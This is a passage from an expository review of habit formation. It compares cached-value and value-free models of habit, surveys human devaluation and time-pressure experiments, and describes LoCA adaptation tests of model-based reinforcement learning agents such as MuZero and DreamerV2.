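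The account could also explain why surprise might restore goal-directed control. Pauli and colleagues write that in such models, a sequence that stops producing the expected result breaks up into its separate actions, and the animal evaluates each one again. That would fit Bouton's finding that rats became sensitive to devaluation after the lever unexpectedly delivered a different pellet.

If habits are sequences of actions, a rat that presses a lever for unwanted food is still using the press as a means to an end. It starts the routine to get the usual result, without evaluating the individual actions. The tea drinker makes a similar mistake without having come to like sugar any more than before.

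### Habits without values

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, return to the older idea that a stimulus can trigger a habit directly, with no expectation about the outcome. In their model, taking an action in a situation makes the animal more likely to take it there again, whether or not the action was rewarded.

*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* illustrates the objection to cached values with a dog that gets a treat whenever it obeys an order. Model-free learning explains very well why the dog comes to obey, but the treat drives all of that learning, whereas a habit is supposed to be independent of its outcome. Defenders of cached values can reply that this confuses independence from what an outcome is worth now with independence from what it was worth in the past. Cached values are independent only of the outcome's current worth, while the habits that Miller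 and colleagues describe are independent of both. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* points out that people acting on cached values respond to past rewards instead of present goals, as do people acting on habits as psychologists traditionally understood them.

They replace the cached value with a habit strength, H, which records how consistently the animal has performed an action in a situation. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* uses their equation, and *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* writes out the same kind of rule for chosen and unchosen actions. When the animal performs the action,

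H ← H + α (1 − H)

and when it does something else in that situation,

H ← H + α (0 − H)

Here α is again a learning rate, and there is no reward term. Repeating the action moves its strength part of the way towards 1, and choosing an alternative moves it part of the way towards 0. With repetition, strength therefore grows quickly at first and then levels off, which is also how people describe the growth of their own habits.

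If pressing starts with a strength of 0 and the learning rate is 0.005, its strength is 0.39 after 100 presses in a row and 0.92 after 500. We can see the effect in a devaluation test by adding this strength to the planner's estimate, which is −0.45 for pressing and 0.2 for grooming, and assuming that the rat has no habit of grooming.

| Presses in training | Habit strength | Planner's estimate | Total for pressing | Total for grooming | Choice |
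|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 | −0.45 | −0.06 | 0.20 | Groom |
| 500 | 0.92 | −0.45 | 0.47 | 0.20 | Press |

The rat with less training responds to devaluation and the overtrained rat does not, which matches what Adams found in 1982. The result depends on the invented numbers, and simple addition leaves out the model's changes in the relative weight of habits and goals. Still, the example shows that overtraining can produce insensitivity to devaluation without any stale estimate, since both rats in the table estimate the value of pressing correctly.

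Reward still plays a role in Miller and colleagues' model, because the goal-directed system gives the rat its reason to start pressing. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues explain that the habit system counts every past action, including those the goal-directed system chose. A rat that presses often because it wants food therefore builds a habit that does not depend on wanting food.

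A simulated animal chose between two actions. The first paid off half the time and the second never did, until the payoffs were swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon learned that the second action was now better. The habit system kept favouring the first and changed only after the animal had been choosing the second consistently, long after the swap. The goal-directed system's weight had gradually fallen as the habit grew, and it rose again after the swap.

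The model also explains the results of the two tests that cached values cannot explain. Free food cannot weaken a habit that never depended on food. In omission training, pressing makes the animal lose its food, but each press still strengthens the habit. Miller and colleagues further show that the model reproduces the effect of reward schedules on how fast habits form, and the common tendency of people and animals to repeat their last choices even when they gain nothing by it.

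Extinction should distinguish the two theories, because an unrewarded press lowers a cached value but raises habit strength. In the example, another hundred presses without food would increase the strength from 0.92 to 0.95. A rat that always chose the action with the higher total would never stop pressing. Real rats do stop, and the value-free model can account for this if choices are partly random. The rat then sometimes grooms, which weakens its habit of pressing each time. Giving an animal something else to do in front of the lever should therefore break a value-free habit more effectively than withholding the food. Experiments would have to allow for the goal-directed system, which also learns during extinction that the lever no longer works.

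Brain studies provide some independent evidence. According to Miller and colleagues, model-free and model-based signals appear in largely the same brain regions, mostly ones that goal-directed actions depend on, whereas damage to the regions that support habits has quite separate effects. They therefore place both ways of learning values in the goal-directed system and propose a habit system without values.

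Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, looked for the signal from which a value-free habit would learn. The quantity 1 − H in the equation is an action prediction error, which is larger the more unusual an animal's action is for the situation. She fitted five models to recordings of dopamine from the tail of the striatum in mice, and action prediction errors described the recordings better than reward prediction errors did. This makes it plausible that at least one region of the brain has the kind of signal a value-free habit needs. The result is compatible with reward prediction errors in other regions, for which there is a great deal of evidence.

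In a 2025 paper in Nature Human Behaviour, Anne Collins argued that cached values may be unnecessary even for some learning that clearly depends on reward. She studied people learning by trial and error which response to make to each picture. A combination of working memory and a slow, habit-like process explained their choices better than the usual models of value learning. Working memory holds what has recently succeeded, while the slow process links responses to pictures without estimating how much reward they bring. Together they can look like a single process that gradually improves its cached values.

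The sequence theory is compatible with the theory of value-free habits. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* describes a model in which people form habitual sequences through repetition alone. The model fitted their behaviour, and learning a sequence made them faster and more accurate. On a combined account, a rat would link pressing with approaching the tray because it so often does one after the other, and the food would matter only because it made the rat do so.

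### What could become an end

If habits store no value, they contain nothing that could become a final end. A strength of 0.92 records how regularly the rat has pressed the lever. Because it doesn't estimate reward, it can't become false when the rat loses interest in sugar. It also gives the rat no reason to want the lever down, to look for another way of moving it, or to be frustrated when it sticks. An overtrained rat's pressing would then be a movement without an aim, explained by neither a mistaken estimate of reward nor a new end.

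Allport would have welcomed this, since he did not count fully automatic habits as motives. It is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain Allport's sailor or Mill's miser by the same process that makes a rat insensitive to devaluation. Repetition might explain why a retired sailor still wakes at four in the morning, but not why he misses the sea.

Miller and colleagues put model-free learning in the goal-directed system, so a new end could still develop from the values there. Something like this must explain why rats worked for a light after the food associated with it had been devalued. Repetition can strengthen pressing once it has begun, but it cannot explain why a rat would come to prefer a lever that turns on the light over one that does nothing.

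## Tests on people, 2009 to 2026

After Adams's rats had made 500 rewarded presses, devaluing the food no longer had a detectable effect on their pressing. Since 2009, psychologists have tried to show that longer training also gives people habits, and most attempts have failed. Some researchers think people form habits too quickly for the experiments to detect any effect of further training. Others think the experimenters have mistaken ordinary wanting for habit.

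### One day of training against three

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) had the first apparent success, in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*. They adapted the rat experiment for 31 people in a brain scanner. Abstract patterns on a screen signalled which key to press, and pressing it sometimes earned one of two snacks, which participants would receive at the end. Sixteen trained on one day and fifteen on three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it, and went back to pressing the keys, which now earned nothing. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had eaten, but the three-day group kept pressing for it. Activity in the posterior putamen, part of the striatum, had increased as training went on.

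*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, in which longer training did not produce stronger habits. Two of them repeated the snack experiment. If the original effect was as large as it seemed, eight people per group would have given an 80% chance of detecting it. De Wit and colleagues used at least 24 per group because small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they find.

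In another of the five, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to the wrists. A white square on the left of the screen meant that a shock to the left wrist was coming unless the student pressed the left pedal in time, and likewise on the right. One group saw each signal twice and the other saw it 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. The students with more practice pressed the useless pedal no more than the others did. This is weaker evidence than the repeats of the snack experiment, because 33 trials in one session is little training compared with three days. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* (2019) also reports no effect from a fivefold increase in training, and suggests that an effect might need several sessions.

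Eva Pool and colleagues then ran the snack experiment in several laboratories, with a preregistered analysis plan. On average, people cut back on the snack they had eaten by similar amounts after one day of training and after three. In 2023 Rani Gera and colleagues repeated the experiment in a brain scanner, as in the original. Being scanned can be stressful, and stress may weaken planning, so the scanner might have produced the original result. Gera and colleagues found almost the same result as Pool and colleagues.

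### Habits within a day, or food that people still wanted

Participants varied widely around these averages. When Pool's and Gera's teams sorted them by how much they had changed their pressing, most people in both training groups had hardly changed it. A minority had changed a great deal and accounted for the average. Pool's team had not planned this analysis in advance. Both teams concluded that one day of the task is enough to form a habit in most people, so two more days can add little.

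It is less surprising that habits can form within a day given how many presses people make. A typical version of the task gives the one-day group about 12 minutes of active pressing. Someone who presses twice a second would make 1,440 presses, about 720 on each key.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, reject this explanation. They argue that if repetition strengthens habits, three days should produce stronger habits than one, unless habits reach full strength in the first session. They think this unlikely, because an animal that formed habits so fast would often get stuck with them before it knew whether its surroundings were stable.

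But the argument depends on how quickly habits grow. In the previous section's value-free example, a habit had a strength of 0.92 after 500 presses, so further training could add at most 0.08. Human habits might level off that early, but the snack experiments do not measure whether they do.

Their other objection, that many participants may still have wanted the snack, is more convincing. Nobody had to eat the winnings during the test, so a person who was full could sensibly go on earning crisps to eat later. Some participants may have stopped eating early because they were embarrassed or wanted to finish sooner. Others may have pressed because they were bored or thought that earning more snacks meant doing better in the experiment.

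Earlier research makes this plausible. Hogarth and Chase let smokers smoke until they were satisfied, and found that tobacco cues still made them work for cigarettes. The smokers knew they would want another soon. Eder and Dignath found that devaluation has less effect when people can take the reward home.

Someone who has filled up on crisps may keep pressing for more so that she can eat them tomorrow. Her pressing meets the technical definition of a habit, since being full has not changed it, but she wants the crisps and knows that pressing earns them. She may also be right about how much she will enjoy them, unlike Dickinson, who was wrong about the watermelon. The crisps are still an instrumental end for her, and the experimenter has misjudged their value.

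### Gold that costs money

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money as the reward, which avoided the problem of participants saving food for later. Their participants were students at the University of Málaga, 107 of whom passed a check that they had learned which pattern led to which reward. Pressing the right key sometimes brought up a picture of a diamond or a gold bar, and each picture added the same amount to the student's final payment, which could reach €15. The rewards followed an interval schedule averaging ten seconds. One group of 55 completed two blocks of training in one day, and the other 52 students completed 12 blocks over three days.

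The students then received a message that a crisis had begun and that acquiring gold would now reduce their money. They rated how pleasant they found each reward on a scale from −5 to 5, then began an extinction test in which no pictures appeared.

Both groups sharply reduced their pressing for the reward that now cost money. The effect of devaluation did not differ reliably between one day and three days of training. When the researchers sorted the students as Pool and Gera had done, 71 had changed a lot and 36 had changed less, so the persistent group was a minority this time. Most people in that group had still cut back somewhat, and on average they had changed about as much as the people the earlier studies classed as sensitive to devaluation.

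The students who persisted more also tended to give the devalued reward higher ratings. The rank correlation between how well devaluation had worked and how much pressing changed was 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues then reanalysed the earlier data and found that people whose liking for the eaten snack had fallen further relative to the other snack also cut back more on pressing for it. The correlations were 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's. A drop in general hunger did not predict the change in pressing in either dataset.

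They also found a fault in how all three studies sorted people. Each person's score was the drop in pressing for the devalued reward, minus any drop for the other reward. Suppose one student presses three times a second for each reward, then stops pressing for gold, the devalued one, and presses for the other as before. Her score is 3. Another student does the same but presses only once every five seconds, so his score is 0.2. His low score makes him look habitual, although he has also stopped pressing for gold. The studies had misclassified some real students in this way.

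The same fault complicates a surprising result. In the three-day group, 77% of students counted as sensitive to devaluation, compared with 56% in the one-day group. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that the students with more training understood the task better and were less confused by the message. But the ratings don't support this, since the gap in liking between the two rewards was, if anything, larger in the one-day group. The three-day group had also been pressing more overall, so its pressing could drop by more.

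The experiment makes it much harder to believe that this task makes most people's behaviour habitual within a day, because a message about money stopped so many of them. But the experiment had no comparison group that ate snacks, and switching from food to money changed more than how complete the devaluation was. A written rule may encourage people to think about what they are doing in a way that a full stomach does not.

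The correlation also does not show that the people who persisted were acting purely to get the reward. If habits and goals add together, as in Pérez and Dickinson's model, a stronger dislike will reduce pressing more even when a habit is present. If the food in the value-free example had fallen in worth to −1 instead of −0.5, the planner's estimate would have been −0.9, and the total for pressing only 0.02, less than the 0.2 for grooming. The overtrained rat would have stopped pressing, although its habit was as strong as before. Losing money may have affected the students in this way. The correlations are also modest, so liking leaves most of the differences between people unexplained.

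The evidence that training made no difference is fairly weak. A statistical comparison favoured the explanation with no training effect over the one with it by a ratio of only 1.6 to 1. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think their students may still have had habits, because people who can respond at their own pace have time to overrule them.

### When pressing prevents the reward

Devaluation might be the wrong test for people. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) kept the reward as good as before but made pressing counterproductive. In training, a shape appeared on a screen for two minutes at a time. Each second, participants had a 60% chance of earning coins if they pressed the key for that shape, and no chance if they didn't. In the test, pressing still gave them a 60% chance, but not pressing gave them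 a 90% chance.

Every participant received moderate training on one shape and about four times as much or more on another, over three days. The table shows the proportion of seconds in which they pressed.

| Experiment | People | Training, less practised shape | Training, overtrained shape | Test, less practised shape | Test, overtrained shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 88% | 90% | 36% | 38% |
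| Second | 57 | 88% | 92% | 63% | 62% |
| Third | 147 | 91% | 91% | 38% | 40% |

People pressed much less once pressing had become harmful, and extra training made no reliable difference. When Molinero and colleagues looked only at the first test each person took, they found weak evidence in the first experiment that overtraining increased persistence. They ran the larger third experiment to check this and found no such evidence.

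People persisted most in the second experiment. In the other two, they had met the reversed rule on the first day with a third shape, so they may have been quicker to suspect it when it came back. This suggests that some persistence comes from not noticing the change. Participants also rated how far pressing caused or prevented coins, and those who still thought pressing caused coins pressed more during the test. They were acting on old information to get something they still wanted.

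Stephan Nebe and colleagues had also found that four days of training did not make people less sensitive to such changes. Their experiment changed the rule often during training, which may have kept people alert. In the between-person comparison of their second experiment, Molinero and colleagues kept the rule stable until the test and still found no habit. They acknowledge that three days of training may be too short. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) criticizes laboratory studies more broadly, because people train intensively for a few days in a strange setting, whereas everyday habits develop over weeks or months in familiar places. According to its title, a new task can induce habits in people, so the failures do not show that longer training can never do so.

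### Limiting the time to think

If people form habits but overrule them, giving them less time to respond should expose the habits. Robert Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019 by teaching people to respond to four symbols with four different keys. Some people practised much longer than others. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to respond on the fourth. The symbol appeared at an unpredictable moment before the fourth tone, and the researchers varied that moment to control how long each person had to prepare.

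When people had about 0.3 to 0.6 seconds to prepare, those with more practice pressed the old key more often than those with less. The difference disappeared when they had longer to prepare. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports a similar pattern over longer response times. Overtraining biased people towards the more practised behaviour when they responded after about 0.5 to 1 second, but the effect had largely gone by 2.5 to 3 seconds.

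Swapping keys does not devalue anything, so these results might not apply to devaluation. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) compared key swaps with devaluation. Participants helped a character called Sam, who liked meeting people and seeing nature, by contacting four organisations. Each organisation had to be reached either by phone or by bicycle, and led to a picture of a face or a landscape. Everyone made 1,440 choices over six days.

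For 29 participants, Sam then grew bored of either people or nature, and the participants had to stop contacting the organisations that led to it. For another 28, two of the organisations changed how they wanted Sam to contact them, a test known as response remapping. In both tests, participants had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response.

Remapping gave the expected result. With less than half a second to prepare, people were right 89% of the time about organisations that had not changed, but only 64% of the time about those that had. Errors from using the old method fell by 19 percentage points with slightly longer to prepare and by 28 points with the longest time.

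Devaluation gave a much less clear result. Even with the least time to prepare, people held back on about 83% of the trials where they should have. Responses for the devalued picture increased slightly with more time to prepare, whereas a fast habit should make them decrease. Two people who did the opposite of what they were told accounted for much of this increase.

People under time pressure also failed to respond when they should have, so counting only responses to the devalued picture can hide a habit. Rafei and colleagues therefore compared responses to devalued and valued pictures in a single score, from 0 (distinguished perfectly) to 1 (not distinguished at all). The score fell from 0.38 when people had the least time to respond to 0.32 when they had the most. A comparable score for remapping fell from 0.50 to about 0.10.

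Some of the persistence after devaluation probably came from poor knowledge. When asked which picture followed which organisation, participants were right 93% of the time at the start of training but 79% by the last day. The researchers corrected their mistakes before the test, yet those who had known less still tended to distinguish less between valued and devalued pictures. The drop in knowledge may itself be part of forming a habit, because people who can choose correctly without thinking of the outcome have little reason to remember it. But each correct choice earned points whichever picture appeared, so participants could have been pursuing the points all along rather than the pictures.

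Both groups trained for the same length of time, and neither was compared with a group that had little training, so the experiment cannot show how much of the early error came from practice. Since there were only two ways to contact an organisation, a hurried guess would also match the old response half the time.

Yue Du and Adrian Haith offer another reason why the tests disagree. Their experiments suggest that, with practice, choosing which response to make becomes habitual much sooner than deciding whether to respond at all. People who have to hold back need to control only whether they respond, and can often do so even in a hurry. They found that overtraining made people fail to hold back only when the responses used associations people had known for years, such as matching A with 1 and B with 2. People also have to hold back in snack experiments and contingency degradation tests, which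 may be why these so rarely detect an effect of training.

### Slower switching after overtraining

An experimenter can also devalue an outcome and give people something else worth doing. In *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, Michiels, Man and colleagues (2026) used a task of this kind that David Luque and colleagues had developed. A cookie appeared between two aliens, and participants chose which alien to feed. The right alien gave gold or a diamond, each worth 100 points, and the wrong one gave a coin worth 5. The task ran for three days, and on the first two, some cookies appeared three and a half times as often as others.

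The researchers then announced that gold, for example, was worth nothing. For a cookie that had earned gold, the best choice was now the other alien, which gave 5 points. With overtrained cookies, people made more mistakes than their training performance would have predicted, and when they did switch, it slowed them down more than it did with other cookies. Thirty-three people did this in a brain scanner. In a separate experiment with 26 people, the researchers stimulated the left premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. Stimulation improved performance both in training and after devaluation.

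Extra training therefore affected even people who chose correctly. The researchers measured slowing relative to each person's speed in training, when people were already faster with the overtrained cookies, so some of the extra slowing may reflect that faster start. But Luque's team had found that overtraining caused extra slowing when people had half a second to respond and not when they had four seconds. This fits the idea that people prepare the old response first and then have to replace it.

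Researchers cannot yet treat remapping tests and tests of slower switching as measures of the same thing. When Pablo Martínez-López and colleagues gave the same people both tests, the two scores did not correlate.

A response that half a second of thought can prevent is also unlikely to reflect a new final end. A person who feeds the wrong alien in a hurry doesn't want to feed it, and she corrects herself once she has time. Allport's banker, by contrast, could think about the sea all afternoon and still want to go back.

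Fast reactions need not come from outdated cached values either. Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025), in *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*, re-examined an earlier study in which people chose between two invented groups. Choosing the first group led to one shape and then a gain of points, while choosing the second led to another shape and then a loss. The experimenters then showed people that the shapes had swapped outcomes, without showing the groups. People could work out which group would now earn them points, but in a test of automatic reactions they still preferred the first group. The original researchers concluded that automatic preferences rely on cached values.

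Melnikoff and Kurdi suspected that people had come to see the first group as morally better because it seemed to have given them points on purpose. The shapes' outcomes had changed while neither group was there, so people had no reason to revise that opinion. When Melnikoff and Kurdi repeated the study and asked about morality, the answers supported their explanation. They then redesigned the task to discourage moral judgements, and automatic preferences did follow the new outcomes. Their three experiments included 2,572 people. In the earlier work, the experimenters had changed only one of the reasons for the preference, so the participants resembled Mill's miser if he enjoyed having money as well as spending it.

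### Choosing a goal by its cached value

Most of these experiments assume that a person either repeats an old response or plans a new one. Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, proposed that people combine the two, picking a goal by its cached value and then planning how to reach it. This saves them the effort of working out what each goal would lead to, but still lets them adapt their plan to circumstances.

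In their experiment, people chose between buttons that usually led to a blue or a red screen, where they could win or lose points. Different buttons could lead to the same colour, so in effect people were choosing which colour to aim for. Occasionally a button led to a green screen instead, and every button was equally likely to do this.

Suppose someone presses a button that usually leads to blue, arrives at green by chance, and wins points. On the next trial she has two different buttons, one that usually leads to blue and one that usually leads to red. If she plans everything, she learns from the win that green is good, but neither new button makes green more likely, so she has no reason to change her choice. If she stores values only for buttons, the win raises the value of the first button, which is no longer available. If she stores values for goals, the win raises the value of aiming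 for blue, so she tends to choose the new button that usually leads there.

People tended to credit the win to a goal they had been pursuing but had not reached, and then to use their knowledge of the buttons to pursue that goal in another way. Neither planning alone nor stored values for the buttons would have produced this behavior.

A person who plans every choice might still sensibly choose blue again if she misunderstood the game and thought that aiming for blue makes green more generous. Melnikoff and Kurdi point out that related experiments can underestimate planning when participants interpret the task differently from the experimenter. Checking what participants believed about green would help rule out this explanation.

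If people do choose goals in this way, the cached value of a goal can also become stale. Suppose a woman has had years of good dinners at a restaurant. The chef has left, and she has heard that the food is now poor, but eating there still has a high cached value. If only her movements were stale, she might walk to the old address after the restaurant had moved. Because her goal is stale instead, she looks up the new address, books a table and takes a different bus when her usual one is cancelled, but doesn't reconsider whether to go.

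This looks much more like having an end than habitual lever pressing does. The goal organises her other choices, since she wants the table and the bus only because they get her to the restaurant. She also finds a way round obstacles, a test that a triggered movement would fail. An observer who didn't know about her earlier dinners might reasonably conclude that she wanted to eat there for its own sake.

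The resemblance is limited, because her goal gained its value from good dinners and should lose some with each bad one. She may be overestimating how much she will enjoy the meal. Cushman and Morris studied how winning affects which goal people choose next. To test whether people keep pursuing a goal after its reward loses value, an experimenter would have to train them to pursue it for days, devalue the reward, and then offer them only new ways of reaching the goal.

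Cached values may also influence which goals people consider. *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice* (Morris, Phillips and Cushman, 2016) reports eight experiments, some about food, in which options that had generally been valuable came to mind even when the task ruled them out. People then used more specific information to choose among the options they had thought of. The woman might therefore reject the restaurant once she remembered the chef, but still think of it first the next time she was hungry.

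## Devaluation tests on artificial agents, from 2020

An experimenter has to guess how much people still want crisps after eating their fill. With an artificial agent, she can set the reward herself and switch off learning while she observes its behaviour. van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) used these advantages in *The LoCA Regret* to build a test for reinforcement learning agents, modelled on experiments with animals and people. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation.

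Researchers usually judged model-based agents by how little practice they needed to learn a single task. But an agent can learn fast for many reasons, such as representing what it sees well, so fast learning does not show that it plans. The LoCA test measures whether an agent that learns about a change in one place acts on it everywhere else.

### How the test works

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test, and later researchers have used their version. The environment has two goals, T1 with a reward of 4 and T2 with a reward of 2, and there are no other rewards. T1 is surrounded by a zone that the agent can enter but not leave.

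In the first phase, the agent starts from positions all over the environment and trains until it does about as well as possible, which usually means going to T1. The reward at T1 then drops to 1 without notice. In the second phase, every training run starts inside the zone around T1, so the agent experiences the lower reward but nothing outside the zone. From time to time, the experimenters pause learning, place the agent at positions across the whole environment, and measure how much reward it collects. The agent passes if it comes close to the best possible result in both phases.

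The zone serves the same purpose as the cage without a lever, where the rat learned about the sugar but could not press. Stopping all learning is stricter than disconnecting the lever, because a rat in extinction can still learn that pressing produces nothing. A rat might seem to pass the test merely by becoming sluggish, but the agent has to travel to T2 to pass.

The discount factor in van Seijen's simplest experiment was 0.97. At that rate, if the agent is ten steps from each goal, each reward is worth about 0.74 of its full amount.

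| | Going to T1 | Going to T2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of agent, before the change | 2.95 | 1.47 | T1 |
| Ideal model-based agent, after the change | 0.74 | 1.47 | T2 |
| Model-free agent, after the change | 2.95 | 1.47 | T1 |

The model-free agent's cached values fall inside the zone, where it has been practising, but stay the same outside, where it has taken no actions since the change. It therefore walks to T1 and collects 1 when it could have had 2. The ideal model-based agent recalculates both values from what it now knows about T1.

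### Simple agents and MuZero

The original test had a third phase, in which the agent could practise everywhere with the new rewards. Van Seijen and colleagues scored each agent by how long it kept failing to reach T2. An agent that failed every trial for 10,000 training steps and then always succeeded would score 10,000, and a perfect planner would score 0. They tested several simple agents on a grid 25 squares long and 4 wide.

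| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, which updates one cached value per step | 39,520 |
| Sarsa(λ), which updates cached values along a trail of recent steps | 14,920 |
| One-step model, with a full recalculation at every step | 0 |
| One-step model, recalculating only the current square | 1,720 |
| Model that predicts two steps ahead | 24,870 |
| Model that predicts five steps ahead | 34,770 |

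Q-learning did badly because it passes a change in value back only one step at a time. The agent with full recalculation scored 0 even when the researchers cut its learning rate to a tenth. It then took about eleven times as long to learn the same task from scratch, so the test separates planning from fast learning.

Looking five steps ahead worked much worse than looking one step ahead because the five-step model predicts where the agent will be five steps after an action if it otherwise behaves as usual. By the end of the first phase, the agent usually goes to T1. The model therefore predicts that the agent will turn back towards T1 even after a step towards T2, and practice inside the zone cannot correct this. A successor representation passes the ordinary lever test but should fail here, because its stored predictions also depend on past behaviour.

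van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero, a program from 2019 that plans with a learned model and had set records on Atari video games. Its task was a version of Mountain Car, in which a cart's engine is too weak to drive straight up a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom of the valley with the cart almost at rest. Depending on its settings, MuZero scored between 2,240 and 6,120. Sarsa(λ), which has no model, scored 7,300.

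Wan and colleagues object to reading MuZero's lower score as a sign that it was partly planning, because the agent practises everywhere in the third phase, so anything that speeds up ordinary learning lowers the score. Their objection is a good reason to read the result simply as a failure, and their simplified version of the test only sorts agents by whether they adapt.

MuZero has a model but, like the simulated animal of Okitsu and Sakai, it looks only some way ahead and uses a cached value for whatever lies beyond. The goals in Mountain Car were 80 to 120 steps away. MuZero ran 50 simulations before each move, and each simulation extends the search by at most one step, so its choices depended heavily on cached values. Wan and colleagues think MuZero failed partly because it updates those values only for situations it has actually visited, which in the second phase means situations inside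 the zone.

Three small planners on the grid illustrated the point. All three learned the first task about equally well. The one that recalculated the values of randomly chosen squares passed the test. The others, which recalculated only the current square's value or used a two-step model, failed.

Both failing planners collected less reward after the change than Sarsa(λ). Sarsa(λ) kept going to T1 and got 1 each time, while the failing planners mostly moved back and forth and got nothing. Low reward after devaluation is therefore not enough to show that an agent is still pursuing the old outcome, and the experimenter also has to look at where the agent goes.

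### Old records and forgotten rewards

Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents from 2019 and 2020 that learn a model of their surroundings with neural networks. The agents saw small images of a two-jointed arm and had to hold its tip over one of two targets in opposite corners. Both learned the first task well, but neither adapted when the reward at T1 fell.

These agents keep past experience in a replay buffer, a store of records that they sample at random to train the model. After the reward at T1 changed, the buffer still held many records of the old reward of 4. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) found that DreamerV2 with a large buffer still predicted a reward of about 2.5 for T1 at the end of the second phase, when the true reward was 1.

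A model trained on equal numbers of old and new records would predict their average, which is also 2.5. This is more than the reward of 2 at T2, so an agent that planned perfectly with such a model would still go to T1. If the model always predicts the average, its prediction drops below 2 only when more than two thirds of the T1 records are new.

Clearing the buffer did not solve the problem. When Wan and colleagues emptied it at the start of the second phase and refilled it with new experience, DreamerV2 learned the correct reward for T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else, including at T2, so it had no reason to go there. Neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they train only on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

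Dyna, which updates cached values by replaying remembered situations, passed the test when its model was simple enough. Wan and colleagues modified a version that uses linear estimates instead of neural networks, so that learning about one situation had little effect on its predictions for others. This version adapted almost perfectly to the changed reward. A neural network version did not, and with longer training in the second phase it eventually forgot the reward at T2 altogether.

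Unlike a purely model-free learner, DreamerV2 with a large buffer wrongly predicted a particular outcome, the reward at T1. In this respect it was more like Dickinson on his way to the watermelon stalls than an overtrained rat. But DreamerV2 had reached T1 many times since the reward fell, while Dickinson had not yet tasted watermelon again.

### Two remedies

When an ordinary buffer is full, it discards its oldest record, wherever that record came from. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues used a buffer that instead discards the oldest record from the neighbourhood of the new one, so new experience near T1 replaces old experience near T1 and the records about T2 remain.

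To learn which situations are near each other, the agent first moves at random and trains a network to give similar codes to situations one action apart. In Mountain Car, the new buffer held about 30,000 records by the end, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer. A neural network version of Dyna now adapted in Mountain Car and in a small grid world, and PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted in the arm task. DreamerV2 also succeeded when the targets moved to new positions in every run.

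In the grid world, two agents with very large ordinary buffers came close to the best possible result for a time and then got worse. They did well while new records about T1 outnumbered the old ones and the buffer still held enough records about the rest of the grid. As practice near T1 continued, the records about the rest of the grid disappeared. An experimenter who tested either agent only once could have classed it as adaptive or not, depending on when she tested it.

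Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divided the model instead. Their agent groups situations by the reward they bring and keeps a separate reward prediction for each group. When a group yields a reward unlike any the agent has seen there, the agent deletes that group's old records and retrains only that part of the model. It adapted faster than agents with the 2023 buffer. It also adapted when rewards varied at random, and when movement near T1 was unreliable as well.

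In every run, the agent settled on three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else. This grouping suits the LoCA test well because the test has exactly two rewarding places and changes one of them. It is less clear how the agent would divide an environment with hundreds of slightly different rewards. The 2023 remedy has a similar limit, because random movement may not reach enough of a large environment for the agent to learn which places are near each other. In the original task with the arm, reaching a target took only about 25 actions.

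PlaNet and DreamerV2 therefore failed because of how they stored and used experience, and changing this was enough to make them adapt. The researchers did not try either remedy on MuZero, so the cause of its failure in 2020 is less certain. The agents were also early designs working on small tasks, so the results may not hold for later agents. The experiments did not vary how long the agents trained before the change, so they cannot show whether artificial agents have anything like the overtraining effect Adams found in rats.

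### A model-free training method and a model-based pattern

MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 had models but failed to act on a change. Conversely, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018) describes a network that was trained with a model-free method but then behaved as though it were model-based.

The researchers used the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. In each round, the agent chooses between two actions, A1 and A2. A1 leads to situation S1 80% of the time and to S2 otherwise, and those probabilities are reversed for A2. S1 and S2 each give a reward with some probability, and these reward probabilities change from time to time.

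The informative rounds are those in which an action leads to its less likely state. Suppose the agent chooses A1, arrives at S2 by chance and gets a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A1 again, because A1 came before the reward. A model-based learner becomes more likely to choose A2, because A2 usually leads to S2.

Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, whose internal activity carries over from one moment to the next. Its input included its last action and the reward that followed. As in ordinary model-free learning, training used reward prediction errors to adjust the network's weights, the strengths of the connections between its units. The researchers then fixed the weights and tested the network on new rounds. The network showed the model-based pattern in all eight training runs. It also predicted rewards, and a model-based calculation accounted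 for 89% of the variation in its prediction errors. A model-free calculation accounted for almost none.

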